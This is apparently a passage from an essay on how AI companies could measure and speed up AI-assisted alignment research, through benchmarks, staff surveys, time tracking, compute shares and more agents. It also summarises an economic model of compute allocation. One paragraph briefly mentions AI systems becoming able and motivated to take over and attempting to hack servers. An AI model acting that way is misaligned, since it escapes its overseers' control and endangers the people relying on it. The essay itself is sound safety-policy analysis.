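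Evaluations are among the easiest places to start, since companies already run many of them. A company would give each new model both alignment and capabilities research tasks and compare how much it had improved on each. But most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would have to write more for interpretability, attacking models to find their flaws, and choosing research ideas.

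Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Once a model gets nearly full marks before training, the test can't measure how much the training improved it.

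Chan and colleagues describe controlled trials in which people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. Such trials would come closer than a benchmark to measuring *s* and *k*, but they require paying skilled researchers. The results would also depend on the researchers' expertise and the tasks they are given.

Surveys are much cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, then comparing, for example, the safety team with the pretraining team. They acknowledge that people may overrate a new tool, or underrate it once they take it for granted. METR (2026) raised similar problems in its review of an Anthropic risk report, and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its concerns included the survey's sample size and framing, and the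 difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Comparing teams avoids part of this problem, because the comparison still holds if everyone overstates their gains by the same proportion. But alignment researchers may be more sceptical of AI than their colleagues, or use it for different things. Small teams also make real differences hard to detect. With 20 respondents in each team and answers that vary with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the difference between the team averages would have a standard error of about 13 points, so a survey could easily miss a real difference of 10 points.

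A clear difference between teams wouldn't establish a training differential, because one team may have more chips, better access or easier tasks. To estimate *f*, a company could use software that records how researchers divide their time, which Chan and colleagues also propose. The company would need to subdivide their suggested categories, such as coding and analysing results, to separate, for example, checking a statistic from deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty.

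### More computing power and agents for alignment

A company can also favour alignment research by giving it more chips and more agents, which doesn't require separating any skills. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how companies allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate, which covers only the week of July 13 to 20. AI-driven research and development used about 12% that week.

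Suppose Anthropic raised safety research's share of its computing power from 6% to 12%, and assume for simplicity that the rest, which would fall from 94% to 88%, all goes to capabilities research. If output were proportional to computing power, safety research would gain on capabilities research by a factor of 2.1. Returns probably diminish, but even if output grew only with the square root of computing power, the factor would be 1.46. That is slightly more than perfect training of the specific skills could achieve in the first model with *f* = 0.3. The shift in computing power would match the more modest training in that example, which had a ratio of 1.14, if doubling safety research's computing power raised its output by only about 12%.

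But more agents won't help much with work they can't do. If alignment teams got enough agents to make shared work ten times as fast, but specific work still took 30 days, the 100-day project would take 37 days. That is 2.7 times as fast, and extra agents alone could never make it more than 3.3 times as fast. If the agents had also learned to do the specific work five times as fast, the project would take 13 days instead of 37. The training would then make alignment research 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.32 times without the extra agents. Training specific skills therefore helps most at a company that also gives alignment research plenty of agents.

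In a related argument about labour, *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests that existing methods might let people use AI to vastly increase the work done on alignment before AI systems are both able and motivated to take over. People would need to recognise progress on parts of the problem, perhaps by training AI to imitate productive researchers, and to recognise dangerous actions such as attempts to hack the servers. The first requirement runs into the familiar difficulty with feedback, which more chips don't remove.

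Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Extra chips for safety research must come from one of the other two uses. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level of capability and delays better services for customers. Taking them from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive.

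In Gan's baseline case, shifting resources from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In a version that starts at 25%, the probability falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. The percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions about risk and how quickly safety knowledge builds up, so they are better for comparing policies than for prediction.

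Several people have proposed firm commitments. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Another proposal, from the forecaster who expects capabilities research to speed up first, is to let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. If a new model arrives every four months, and productivity gains are again 50% with the new model and 30% with the old one, this head start gives safety research an advantage of only about 3%.

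People outside the large companies could also add computing power. Under one proposal, grantmakers, governments and cloud providers would contribute several million dollars' worth to automated safety research. Its author thinks the main obstacle is building the software and infrastructure for the agents, which could take more than two years. The author also thinks it would be a mistake to wait for better models.

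A company can reverse its allocation of computing power in its next budget, a weakness that a training differential wouldn't share. The overlap between the fields also still matters when allocating computing power. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, there is little disadvantage to committing to one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities.
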